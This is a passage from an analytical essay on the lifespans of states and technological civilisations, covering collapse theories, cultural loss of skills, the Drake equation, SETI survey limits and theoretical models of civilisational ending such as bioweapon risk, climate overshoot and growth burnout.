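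Kemp's exclusions also removed some very long-lived states, which makes older states look more fragile than they were. He left out 30 polities because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. Two of them, Elam (in what is now Iran) and the Venetian Empire, are among the longest-lived in Ciliberti's list, at about 2,000 years and just over 1,000 years.

These biases could account for some of the rise, but missing infant states can hardly explain why the risk keeps rising into the second century. Some separate evidence of ageing comes from recovery times, because a system that is losing resilience often takes longer to recover from each shock. Resilience describes archaeological work that found this pattern among the Pueblo maize farmers of the American south-west. Their population and harvests fell and violence rose in crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285 CE, and each recovery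 was slower than the last. Across the studies, states typically lasted two or three centuries, and old states didn't become steadily more secure.

### Complexity, inequality and conquest

The best-known explanation for the fall of states is the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's. He defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity (Roman 2023, *Theories and Models*). In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, garrisons or canals. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones cost more and achieve less, and each needs permanent upkeep. Eventually the state has no reserves for a crisis, and its subjects may gain so little from it that they don't try to save it. Plunder paid for Rome's early conquests, but later emperors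 had to fund the defence of the frontiers with annual taxes and a debased currency.

Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, turned this idea into an equation. If *x* is an empire's territory as a share of its maximum and *t* is the number of years since its peak (negative before it), territory changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − e^(αt))

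Here *r* is the drive to expand and the exponential term is the burden of administration, which grows at rate α. The empire expands while the burden is smaller than the drive and shrinks once it is larger. The curve fitted all fourteen empires they tried, from the Mongols to Nazi Germany. They also found that Britain's Colonial Service grew from about 1,000 officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, or 5 to 7 percent a year, close to the fitted rate of 7 percent for the burden.

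But the fit is weak evidence for Tainter. The burden in the equation grows with time even if the empire doesn't, so decline is built into the model, not derived from size or complexity. Almost any smooth rise and fall would fit reasonably well, especially since the team removed some abrupt losses from the data, including the Portuguese Empire's loss of 90 percent of its area between 1820 and 1822. For the Islamic Caliphate, the fitted α is so low that the burden would take about 1,300 years to double, four times the period they studied, which is hard to interpret as a bureaucracy growing out of control. Roman and colleagues also exclude Rome, Tainter's most famous case, partly because its administration expanded along with its territory.

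Ciliberti's larger sample is evidence against a slow decline. He measured size roughly, by counting how many modern countries each empire covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries were typically still at their maximum size when they ended. Only longer-lived ones shrank noticeably, over about the last fifth of their existence. He suspects that rare outside shocks, such as invasions or climate crises, end most large empires.

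Historians have made similar objections about Rome. Peter Heather argued in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005) that archaeological surveys show a prosperous countryside in much of the fourth-century empire, which doesn't fit the claim that taxes ruined the peasants. He attributed the western empire's fall more to the Huns and the peoples they drove across the frontier. The eastern empire also had an expensive army and bureaucracy, yet it outlasted the west by almost a thousand years. Tainter's supporters can reply that the east was richer and easier to defend, but then the cost of complexity doesn't predict which half falls.

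Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* (2025) instead emphasises inequality. He calls large states built on coercion "Goliaths". According to Noema's *Humanity's Endgame*, he argues that the features that make them look strong, such as autocracy and complexity, conceal weaknesses. In his account, elites take a growing share of the wealth, compete with one another for it, and leave everyone else poorer and less willing to defend the state. A drought or invasion that the state would once have survived then brings it down. Kemp and his co-authors cite a calculation that wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire reached three-quarters of its theoretical maximum. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability* describes a simple model with the same pattern, in which inequality between factions builds up while a state seems stable, and large upheavals then correct it, sometimes by destroying the state.

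Kemp also asks who loses when a state falls, which *The people's history of collapse* describes as his main contribution to the subject. Subjects who no longer pay taxes or serve in the army may be better off, and skeletons from parts of the former western empire suggest that people grew taller after it fell. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins had already given evidence for the opposite view in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005). He showed that good pottery, tiled roofs and coins were common even in fairly humble Roman households, then became scarce or vanished in much of the west. Both could be true, since people can eat better and still lose access to goods that require long-distance trade.

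Nearly all large agrarian states were very unequal, including those that lasted longest, which is a harder problem for Kemp's explanation. To show that inequality shortens a state's life, researchers would need measurements of inequality in many states at the same age, and few exist. MOROS can't yet be used for this test because it doesn't record why states ended. Kemp lists adding the causes as future work. In *Understanding Collapse* (2017), the archaeologist Guy Middleton objects more broadly that general theories tend to force very different episodes into the same story.

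Several causes may operate at once. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a simulation in which a state enters an internal crisis once it has too many elite members for the available positions. The first states to form would take about 500 years to reach this crisis, but their successors start with larger populations and would take only about 200. Only 30 percent of simulated states ended this way, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had no rival big enough to conquer them, so all fell to internal crises. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how both patterns of risk could be real. The risk from internal pressure rises with age because the pressure builds up over generations, while the danger from neighbours may be much the same at any age.

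### How a society can lose a skill

A population can lose knowledge without any state falling. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2004 that this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 people living there had one of the simplest sets of tools on record. Their ancestors had made bone tools and eaten fish, but had given up both several thousand years earlier.

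In Henrich's model, everyone in a population of *N* tries to copy the most skilled person. Copying is difficult, so the typical learner ends up worse than the expert by an amount α. But learners vary, by an amount that depends on β, and now and then one makes a lucky mistake or has a good idea and surpasses the expert. The next generation then copies that person. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be, so the highest skill changes in each generation by about

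β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α

If this is negative, the skill erodes. Setting it to zero gives the smallest population that can maintain the skill:

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

A skill with α/β of 7 needs a population of about 620 to sustain it, while one with α/β of 9 needs about 4,550, slightly more than Tasmania had. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one, even though nobody became less intelligent or wanted to give it up.

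Archaeologists have objected to the Tasmanian example. Bone tools and fishing disappeared thousands of years after the island was cut off, so isolation alone doesn't explain the timing, although a skill that declines only slightly in each generation could take a long time to vanish. Tasmanians may also have stopped fishing because seals, wallabies and shellfish gave them more food for less work. And some of the tools that Tasmanians lacked may have spread across mainland Australia only after the separation, in which case the islanders never had them.

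In 2016 Krist Vaesen and three colleagues argued that population size has the effect the model predicts only in implausible conditions, and that the model's predictions conflict with archaeological and ethnographic evidence. The model's crucial assumption is that everyone can find and learn from the most skilled person in the whole population, but in many small societies children learn mainly from their parents. If every child copies a parent, average skill changes by 0.577β − α in each generation, regardless of population size, *N*.

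The evidence from other societies is mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones, though they acknowledged that earlier tests had conflicted. Collard nevertheless joined Vaesen in the 2016 critique. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population has a much weaker effect when complexity is defined, following the economist Herbert Simon, by how the parts of a system interact.

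Henrich's mechanism is plausible for a difficult skill that people learn from a few experts, but Tasmania is weak evidence for it. Tasmania better illustrates that a population can lose technology without much danger to its survival, since the islanders lived through more than 10,000 years of isolation with the tools they had. British colonisation in the nineteenth century killed most of them, but their descendants live in Tasmania today.

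### Whether a connected world belongs in the sample

The lifetimes of past states are a reasonable but rough starting point for guessing how long a modern government will last. The global economy is different because it has no ruler to depose and no neighbour to annex it, and none of the survival studies includes anything like it. A hazard of 0.3 to 0.5 percent a year for regimes therefore can't be used as the yearly chance that civilisation will end, still less that humanity will.

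The historian Victor Lieberman measured the gaps between periods of central rule in several countries and found that they shrank, which gives some reason to expect recovery from political breakdown. In Burma the first three gaps lasted 252, 14 and 5 years. In France they fell from about 220 years after the decline of the Carolingian kings to less than two years after the Revolution. Later rulers could rebuild on institutions and a shared identity left by earlier ones. But this evidence also suffers from survivorship bias, because these countries did reunite. The Pueblo crises show the opposite trend, and after the last one the farmers abandoned much of the region, although Pueblo communities still exist.

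Connections between societies should also protect knowledge, because what one society loses can survive in another. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* describes a model in which migration preserves skills and also lets populations that have developed separately combine their inventions into new ones.

This protection depends on societies not failing together. Greece, for example, recovered writing because the Phoenicians still had it. Suppose that ten independent societies know how to do something, and each has a 10 percent chance of losing the knowledge in a given century. The chance that all ten lose it is one in 10 billion. If close links between them add a 1 percent chance of a shock that ruins them all, the chance rises to about one in 100, and removing each society's separate risk would barely lower it. Kemp and his co-authors cite Covid-19 and the financial crisis of 2007–2008 as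 examples of shocks that spread through modern connections.

A large world population may protect knowledge less than it seems to. In Henrich's model, *N* is the number of people who learn a skill, so a manufacturing technique that 500 specialists practise could be lost as easily as the crafts of a small island. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* adds that when many people learn from one source, a population behaves as if it were much smaller. Written instructions and recordings reduce copying errors, but many of them are useless without electricity or trained people to follow them.

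The harm from a global breakdown would depend on which functions fail. In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo (2024) argue that a society can endure a change in its hierarchies as long as it continues to meet basic needs. When a premodern state fell, farmers could usually meet their own basic needs because they grew their own food. Most people today depend on strangers for food, clean water and medicine, and there is no precedent for those supplies failing everywhere at once.

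## What the absence of signals says about how long civilisations last

No global technological civilisation has ended on Earth, so some researchers search the sky for evidence of how long such civilisations last. If civilisations like ours were common and lasted a long time, signals from some of them should be reaching us now. Astronomers have made more than 200 searches over 65 years without a confirmed detection (Grimaldi 2026, *Undetected past contacts with technological species*).

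### The Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake made the first of these searches in 1960, when he pointed a radio telescope in West Virginia at two nearby stars. A year later, while planning a conference on the subject, he wrote down the factors that determine how many civilisations there are to find. Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, gives them as seven terms:

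N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of civilisations in our Galaxy that we could detect at a given time. R is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the share of them with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets around each star that has planets. Life begins on a share fl of the habitable planets, intelligence evolves on a share fi of the planets with life, and a share fc of the intelligent species become detectable. L is the average number of years they stay detectable.

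The first six factors together give Γ, the rate at which detectable civilisations appear, so the equation reduces to N = ΓL. Silence is evidence that N is small but, as with a count of living lineages, the cause could be rare origins or short lives. Silence therefore limits the product of rate and lifetime, and we can infer nothing about lifetime from it unless we already know something about the rate.

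L also differs from how long a civilisation survives. Humans have used radio for little more than a century, and Balbi and Ćirković (2021) point out in *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* that we already rely on it less than we did a few decades ago. A civilisation could stop leaking radio signals after 200 years and then thrive for another million. Conversely, Wright, Haqq-Misra and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Case for Technosignatures* that technology can outlast its makers and even their star.

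### The Great Filter

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues why there was no sign of other civilisations. The question is harder to answer if civilisations can travel between stars. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) reports that most published estimates of the time needed to settle the Galaxy are around 10 million years. That is about a thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

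The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it rare for dead matter to become a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. The filter may be a step our ancestors have already passed, such as the origin of life, or one we still face, such as avoiding self-destruction.

We can estimate the filter's total strength without knowing where it lies. If each of *n* independent attempts has a 3/*n* chance of success, at least one will succeed about 95 percent of the time. So if none of the Galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars has produced a visibly spreading civilisation, the chance that a given star does so is probably below 3 in 100 billion. That chance covers every step, so if biologists found that life begins easily, more of the difficulty would have to lie in later steps, perhaps including some still ahead of us.

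Self-destruction alone could explain the silence only if it happened almost without exception. Sandberg and colleagues note that if 99 percent of civilisations destroyed themselves, this would do little to explain the silence, because the remaining 1 percent could still be numerous.

### A limit of 5,000 years

Some astronomers nevertheless read the silence as a sign that L is short. Science News' *Self-destructive civilizations may doom our search for alien intelligence* describes a calculation by Tom Westby and Christopher Conselice, who assumed that intelligence takes about 5 billion years to evolve, as it did on Earth. With their strictest conditions and an L of 100 years, the Galaxy would contain about 36 communicating civilisations (range 4 to 211). This number is proportional to L, so an L of one million years would give about 360,000. Westby and Conselice suggest that the ability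 to communicate across space may come with the ability to self-destruct.

Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) derive an explicit limit in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*. Suppose that the Galaxy has *P* Earth-like habitable planets, that a share *f* of them produce a technological civilisation once, and that each planet can support life for a time *H*. A planet that produces a civilisation has it for a fraction L/*H* of that time, so

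N = *P* × *f* × L/*H*

Rahvar and Rouhani set *P* at 1 million and *H* at 5 billion years. In their most optimistic case every habitable planet produces a civilisation, so *f* is 1. Then

N = 1,000,000 × L/5,000,000,000 = L/5,000

If N is at most one, counting us, then L is at most 5,000 years. This is an upper bound, not a prediction, and actual lifetimes could be much shorter.

The bound is only as good as the values of *P* and *f*. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anything from 100,000 to 10 million planets plausible, which moves it from 50,000 years to 500. Making intelligence rarer has a much larger effect:

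| Share of habitable planets that produce a civilisation | Bound on L with 100,000 planets | Bound on L with 1 million planets | Bound on L with 10 million planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 years | 5,000 years | 500 years |
| 1 in 100 | 5 million years | 500,000 years | 50,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500 million years | 50 million years | 5 million years |
| 1 in 1 million | No limit | No limit | 500 million years |

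"No limit" means that a civilisation could last as long as its planet stays habitable. Rahvar and Rouhani justify the first row by arguing that evolution tends towards greater complexity, so an industrial species will eventually appear. The record on Earth gives little support for this, since at least eight lineages acquired some of the preconditions for civilisation but only one went on to build a civilisation.

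Even in the first row, 5,000 years is too strict a limit on L. If there were one other civilisation on average, there would still be a 37 percent chance that none existed at a given moment. That chance falls to 5 percent when the average is about three, which corresponds to an L of 15,000 years.

Rahvar and Rouhani also calculate that two civilisations travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would need about 200,000 years to find each other. They conclude that lifetimes between 5,000 and 100,000 years are consistent with the silence, because civilisations could overlap and still die out before making contact. This reasoning works for visits and conversations, but not for one-way signals. A broadcast that lasts 1,000 years takes 1,000 years to pass the Earth, whether it comes from 50 light-years away or 50,000. So if civilisations appear at a steady rate and broadcast in all directions,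 the average number of signals passing us equals the average number of civilisations broadcasting. An incomplete search can explain why we miss those signals, but short lifetimes alone can't.

### How much astronomers have searched

One of the most thorough recent surveys has used the Green Bank Telescope to search 70,857 stars for narrowband radio signals, which no known natural source produces (Margot 2026, *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*). It detected more than 100 million candidate signals, all from human technology. At 95 percent confidence, fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years have a detectable transmitter.

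This limit applies only to transmitters that are always on, broadcast at the frequencies searched and are at least 2,000 times as powerful as the former Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico. The survey could have detected a radar like Arecibo's only within 415 light-years. If a transmitter points at the Earth 1 percent of the time, the limit becomes 100 times weaker, or about 1 star in 160.

If the same limit holds across a galaxy of 100 billion stars, there could be up to about 6 million such transmitters. Rahvar and Rouhani assume only 1 million habitable planets, so every one of them could have a permanent transmitter without contradicting the survey. The survey alone therefore puts no limit on L, even if intelligence always evolves.

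Other searches do little to change this. *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) modelled the more than 6 million background stars that an earlier survey had captured by accident. It concludes that at most about 1 star system in 100,000 within 8,000 light-years has a similarly powerful transmitter, which would still allow about a million such transmitters across the Galaxy. The result covers only signals whose frequency barely drifts, although a planet's rotation and orbit can make it drift considerably. In Margot's simulations, a widely used detection method recovered only 6 to 25 percent of signals that drifted by 2 to 9 hertz per second.

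*A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) looked for strong signals spread over many frequencies. Its limit for stars other than red dwarfs is about 1.5 in 10,000, but it would be nearly twice as high without a selection rule that the team adopted after examining the detections.

Radio signals can also vary in timing, strength and form, so the number of stars searched greatly overstates how complete the search is. In 2010 Jill Tarter and colleagues estimated the share of these possibilities that astronomers had covered. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) compares the full range of possibilities to the Earth's oceans. On that scale, astronomers had sampled between 0.07 millilitres and 2,100 litres, depending on how long transmitters last. Grimaldi notes that the Breakthrough Listen programme alone has since covered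 far more than all searches in the previous fifty years, but still only a tiny part of the possibilities.

Grimaldi therefore separates two explanations for the silence. Either no signal has reached the Earth since 1960, or some have and astronomers missed them. For signals sent in all directions, the expected number that reach us during 65 years of searching is Γ(L + 65). If none did, this number is probably below three. The limit on Γ again depends on L. Very brief signals could begin no more than about five times a century across the whole Galaxy, while signals that last 10,000 years could begin no more than about three times in 10,000 years.

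If astronomers have missed some signals, others may be passing the Earth now. But Grimaldi finds that for a high chance of detecting one from within a few hundred light-years, astronomers must usually have missed an implausible number in the past, in some cases more than the number of habitable planets in that region. He thinks the best prospects lie several thousand light-years away, with only a few signals to find.

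### Uncertainty about how civilisations begin

Sandberg and colleagues argue that the silence seems puzzling mainly because people put single numbers into the Drake equation. Published estimates of N range from 0.0003 to 100 million, but they usually come from multiplying best guesses as if those were certain.

They illustrate the mistake with nine factors that multiply to give the chance that a star produces intelligent life. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the chance is 1 in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 stars that produce intelligent life, and the chance that it contains none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average is still 100, but 21 percent of simulated galaxies are empty, because several factors are sometimes low together.

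Sandberg and colleagues then assigned a realistic range to every factor in the equation. The rate at which life originates was by far the most uncertain, since nobody knows how easily chemistry produces life, so they let it vary by many tens of orders of magnitude. The mean of N was 27 million, but the median was only 0.32. Even before taking the silence into account, they put the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy at 52 percent, and the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 38 percent.

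An empty galaxy is therefore unsurprising, and is little evidence that civilisations die young. Sandberg and colleagues updated their estimates on several kinds of negative evidence, from failed searches of nearby stars to the absence of any interstellar settlement. Their median estimate of the share of planets on which life begins fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on the evidence used. Their median estimate of L, the length of time a civilisation remains detectable, started at one million years and never fell below 450,000.

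A smaller example shows why. Suppose that L is either 1,000 or one million years, with equal odds, and that we would notice any civilisation that existed. Someone who is certain that a civilisation appears every 10,000 years would expect about 100 to exist at a time if L were one million years, so silence would make the shorter lifetime almost certain. Someone who thinks the interval is equally likely to be 100 years, 10,000 years, 100 million years or a trillion years should still give the longer lifetime a 41 percent chance after learning of the silence, because the silence mostly rules out the short intervals.

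None of this is evidence that civilisations last long. The median of one million years comes from assuming that every order of magnitude between 100 and 10 billion years is equally likely. Sandberg and colleagues say their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about the past steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude, or if the share of intelligent species that become detectable were itself radically uncertain. Biologists still know far too little about the origin of life to narrow the first uncertainty that much, so this analysis is more convincing than one that sets *f* at 1.

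### Civilisations that expand

The absence of interstellar settlement had the largest effect in that analysis, raising the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy to 99.6 percent. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) interpret the lack of visible aliens differently, estimating that "loud" civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Loud civilisations expand fast, last long and visibly change the space they occupy; all others are "quiet".

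We would not see loud civilisations because they expand at a large fraction of the speed of light. If one set out from 100 million light-years away at 90 percent of that speed, it would arrive only 11 million years after the light from its departure. At 10 percent, anyone in its path could watch it approach for 900 million years. Species like ours also can't arise in places that a loud civilisation has already taken. Because of this observer selection effect, most species that look at the sky find it empty.

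Hanson and colleagues propose the model to explain why humans appeared so early. If advanced life needs *n* very unlikely steps, the chance of completing them within a time *T* grows as *T*ⁿ. Most advanced life should therefore appear much later than now, around stars that outlast the Sun. Loud civilisations would prevent this later life from appearing by filling the universe first.

If they are right, an empty sky is compatible with civilisations that last for billions of years. But it isn't evidence that civilisations last that long, because the model assumes that loud civilisations never die unless others displace them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) weakens the inference further by suggesting that machines might spread through a galaxy without noticeably changing how it looks.

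### Why we would probably find a long-lived one

L is an average, and a few very long lives can dominate it. Suppose that 99 percent of civilisations last 1,000 years and 1 percent last 10 million. The mean is

0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,990 years

or about 101,000. At a steady rate of appearance, the long-lived civilisations make up 100,000/100,990 of those that exist at a random moment, which is 99 percent. Nearly every civilisation dies young, but nearly every one that astronomers could find is long-lived.

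Rahvar and Rouhani's limit also applies to the mean lifetime, so it doesn't rule out a few civilisations lasting a very long time. The mean would be about 5,000 years if 1 in 2,500 civilisations lasted 10 million years and the rest lasted 1,000.

Balbi and Ćirković tested this bias by simulating a million technosignatures, or signs of technology, within 1,000 light-years of Earth. They assumed that a sign's duration was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude up to a billion years, and kept only the signs whose light would be reaching us today. These had typically lasted a million years or more, and their median age was over 100 million years. If each sign lasted 1,000 years, about 10 million, or roughly one per star system, would have had to appear in that region over the Galaxy's history for one to be detectable now. Ten would be enough if each lasted a billion years.

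The simulation ignores signal strength, and its result depends on how common long-lasting signals are among those that exist. Balbi and Grimaldi (2024) examine this dependence in *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law*. Because keeping a transmitter running takes energy, they assume that longer signals are rarer, with the number of signals of duration L proportional to 1/L^α. The chance of detecting a signal rises in proportion to its duration, so the number we would detect falls more slowly, as 1/L^(α−1). If α is 3, the greater chance of detecting long signals does not make up for their rarity, and a detected signal has a 95 percent chance of lasting less than 20 years. That figure assumes that the shortest possible duration is one year. If the minimum were 1,000 years, the figure would be 20,000 years.

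### What a detection would change

Finding simple life that began independently of life on Earth would make short lifetimes for civilisations more likely. It would show that the origin of life is not extremely rare, removing much of the uncertainty on which Sandberg and colleagues rely. The absence of signals would then be stronger evidence that later steps are unlikely, such as the evolution of intelligence or the survival of civilisations.

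A signal from a civilisation would show that those steps are possible elsewhere too. If it came from something millions of years old, it would also prove that technology can last that long. We would learn little from it about the typical civilisation, because we are more likely to detect long-lived ones, and it might not show that its makers had survived. Balbi and Ćirković point out that a beacon in a stable orbit could go on working after its makers had died out, and that our Voyager probes could outlast us by millions of years.

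Hanson and colleagues think that finding a quiet civilisation would also be bad news for human expansion. In their model, each quiet civilisation has some chance of becoming loud. For us to expect even one quiet civilisation active in the Galaxy today, that chance has to be below about 1 in 10 million if quiet civilisations last a million years, or about 1 in 100 million if they last only 100,000. Finding one would therefore suggest that almost none spread across space, although some might stay quiet by choice and survive for a very long time.

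## Models of how technological civilisations end

We can't infer how long civilisations last from the lack of alien signals, so some researchers have calculated possible lifetimes from what might end them. The results of these theoretical models depend on their assumptions, and nobody has been able to test the models on a civilisation other than our own.

### What a filter has to do

Many of these models are also attempts to identify the Great Filter, which would have to stop almost every civilisation. The share it would have to stop depends on how many civilisations reach our stage. Suppose that *A* civilisations in the Galaxy have done so, and that each has a chance *s* of getting past the filter and spreading visibly. The expected number of visible civilisations is *As*, which is below one only if *s* is below 1/*A*. The filter would therefore have to stop more than 99.9 percent of civilisations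 if a thousand have reached our stage, but only more than 90 percent if ten have.

A danger that destroyed half of all civilisations would matter enormously to us but would explain almost nothing about why we see no others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a technology could be the Great Filter, and so explain that absence, only if virtually all advanced civilisations discover it and the discovery almost always leads to disaster. If 99 percent discover it and 99 percent of those die, about 2 percent of all civilisations still escape.

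*Fermi and Lotka* (2018) suggests that few civilisations may survive because they face many dangers, rather than a single filter. If there were twenty independent dangers and each killed half of the civilisations that reached it, about one in a million would survive. But the dangers are unlikely to be independent, because whatever helped a civilisation survive the first ten would probably help with the next ten.

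### Weapons that many people could use

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, considers what happens when the power to end civilisation spreads from a few leaders to many people. His model has two inputs. *E* is the number of people or groups who could end civilisation, and *P* is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year, deliberately or by accident. The first use ends it. The chance of surviving *y* years is then

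(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

and the median lifetime is about 0.7/(*EP*).

Sotos estimates that *E* is about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. He expects biotechnology to raise it, because the techniques that cure genetic diseases could also cause them and an engineered microbe would spread by itself. About 1.5 million people published scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and almost 180,000 of them published at least five. If *E* reached a million and *P* were one in a billion, the median lifetime would be about 700 years.

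In Sotos's model, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would remain after 80 median lifetimes, or 56,000 years. Sotos points out that this is roughly one for all the stars in the visible universe. His model therefore seems strong enough to be the Great Filter, although any constant hazard would leave the same fraction after 80 median lifetimes, because the number of survivors halves in each one.

The result depends on every civilisation having the same *E* and *P* forever. If one civilisation in a hundred had a *P* a thousand times lower, perhaps because it monitored its laboratories closely, about 95 percent of those civilisations would survive the 56,000 years. Nearly 1 percent of all civilisations would then remain, instead of one in 10²⁴. Sotos correctly notes that variation between people within a civilisation makes it likely to end sooner, since one person determined to destroy it is enough,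 but variation between civilisations increases the share that survive.

Sotos also assumes that every attack succeeds. He set out to generalise an earlier model by Joshua Cooper, in which each of 10 billion people has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of releasing an agent that kills half the population. That is a thousand attacks in the first year, yet humanity lasted 8,000 years on average, because the number of attackers fell with the population. With growth of 2 percent a year, the population would hover around 290,000. A population that small probably couldn't run radio telescopes, so civilisation would have ended long before the species did.

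Sotos doubts that defences will catch up, because there may be a million possible attacks, each needing its own defence, and a vaccine helps only if people can make and distribute it in time. This is a good reason to expect a long period of danger, but it doesn't show that almost every civilisation fails to get through it, which is what a filter requires.

### Resources and climate

A civilisation might also die without anyone attacking it, by damaging the planet it depends on. Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2018), in *The Anthropocene Generalized*, model a population that consumes resources to grow and changes its planet by doing so. The inputs are how much the resources help the population grow, how much they damage the planet, and how much damage the population can tolerate. University of Rochester's *Alien apocalypse* describes four outcomes:

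- The population overshoots, then dies back to a steady level that is a fraction of its peak.
- It switches to a less harmful resource in time and levels off without a disaster.
- It never switches and collapses.
- It switches too late, seems to stabilise for a while, and then collapses anyway.

The last outcome is possible because the planet can keep changing after the harm stops. Adam Frank, who led the work, told Scientific American that the team wasn't claiming any particular planet must follow one of these histories.

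The team based the model partly on Easter Island, where, by their account, the population fell from 10,000 to about 2,000 after people used up its resources. That history, the model's best-known example, is now in serious doubt, though the equations don't depend on it. In 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues analysed the genomes of 15 earlier islanders and found no sign of a crash in the 1600s, when the collapse supposedly happened.

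Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, replaced the abstract planet with a climate model. Burning fuel raises the birth rate and adds carbon dioxide to the air, and the resulting warming raises the death rate. Once fuel has made births plentiful, the equations push the population *N* towards

*N* = *N*ₘₐₓ/(1 + ε²)

where *N*ₘₐₓ is the most people the planet can support and ε is the warming divided by the amount the civilisation can tolerate. For Earth they set that amount at 5°C. Warming of 5°C would then halve the sustainable population, and warming of 10°C would cut it to a fifth.

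Researchers modelled a civilisation and its planet's climate, varying the planet's distance from its star and its initial carbon dioxide level. Climate change cut the civilisation's growth short under a significant range of these conditions. The model also closely matches human population and temperature since 1820, but the researchers had tuned the death rate and emissions per person to achieve this.

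The weakest assumption in this version is that people don't respond to warming. They never change fuels or remove carbon dioxide, and natural removal is too slow to matter. Warming therefore continues as long as anyone is alive, and the only possible steady state is a population of zero. Savitch and colleagues left out any response on purpose, because they wanted to know how easily a civilisation could trigger such a crisis, not whether it could survive one.

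Overshoot does not work as a filter, because the 2018 model includes a sustainable outcome and even a die-off leaves survivors. It could explain why we have detected no other civilisations only if almost all of them switched energy sources too late.

### Collapse and recovery

Wright and colleagues argue that humanity could eventually recover from almost any collapse short of extinction, although it could conceivably lose too much knowledge and too many resources to do so.

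*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulated repeated collapse and recovery over 1,000 years in ten imagined futures. Each civilisation starts with a stock of resources and uses up a fixed amount every year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, stays dormant for some decades, and then restarts with part of its original stock. The main output is the duty cycle, the share of time the civilisation is active, which ranged from about 0.38 to 1.00.

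We can reproduce the lowest figure by hand. In a future called "Living with the Land", the civilisation starts with 600 units and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. After each collapse it lies dormant for 100 years and restarts with 60 units, enough for 24 years. It is therefore active for 384 of the first 1,000 years.

Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that their inputs come from judgement. These inputs largely determine the results. "Living with the Land" describes a low-impact society, yet it has the highest rate of resource use of the ten futures. Two of the most stable futures can't collapse because they have no resource depletion and no disasters. The most useful finding comes from the sensitivity analysis, in which the rate of depletion and the share of resources recovered after a collapse usually mattered most. This finding applies only within the ranges the team chose.

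Civilisations in the simulation always recover from collapse, so we can't use it to estimate how long they last before they end for good. It also does little to explain why we see no signals. Blanco and colleagues suggest that this may be because many civilisations are dormant, but a duty cycle of 0.38 reduces the number active at any moment by less than a factor of three, whereas estimates of how many civilisations exist differ by many powers of ten.

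### Growth that outruns invention

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, argue that success itself could be the danger. They start from research on cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wages, patents, crime and energy use rise faster than population. A city twice the size has more than twice as much of each. If growth follows the same pattern and upkeep is small, a population *N* grows at the rate

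d*N*/d*t* = *aN*^β

where *a* is a constant and β is about 1.2. When β is above 1, the solution reaches infinity in a finite time, 1/(*a*(β − 1)*N*^(β−1)). No real city can do this. It has to collapse or find an innovation that resets its growth, such as a new source of energy or a more efficient way of using one. After each reset the population is larger, so the next crisis arrives sooner.

Wong and Bartlett suggest that the internet is turning the world into one giant city. Eventually crises would come faster than anyone could invent solutions, which they call "burnout". A civilisation that understands this in time could give up growth and aim for stability. They call this "homeostatic awakening" and cite as small examples the ban on chemicals that destroy ozone and the fall in nuclear warheads from over 70,000 to under 14,000. Most civilisations would then have either short lives or much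 longer ones.

With β at 1.2, however, the time to the next crisis shrinks slowly as the population grows. If nothing else changes, the population has to grow 32-fold to halve that time and 100,000-fold to cut it to a tenth. Human population growth has been slowing for decades, so burnout would have to come from something else. Wong and Bartlett speculate that exchanges between artificial agents could raise β, and that above 2 the intervals between crises would add up to a finite total, giving the civilisation a fixed end date. Nobody has measured β for the world as a whole.

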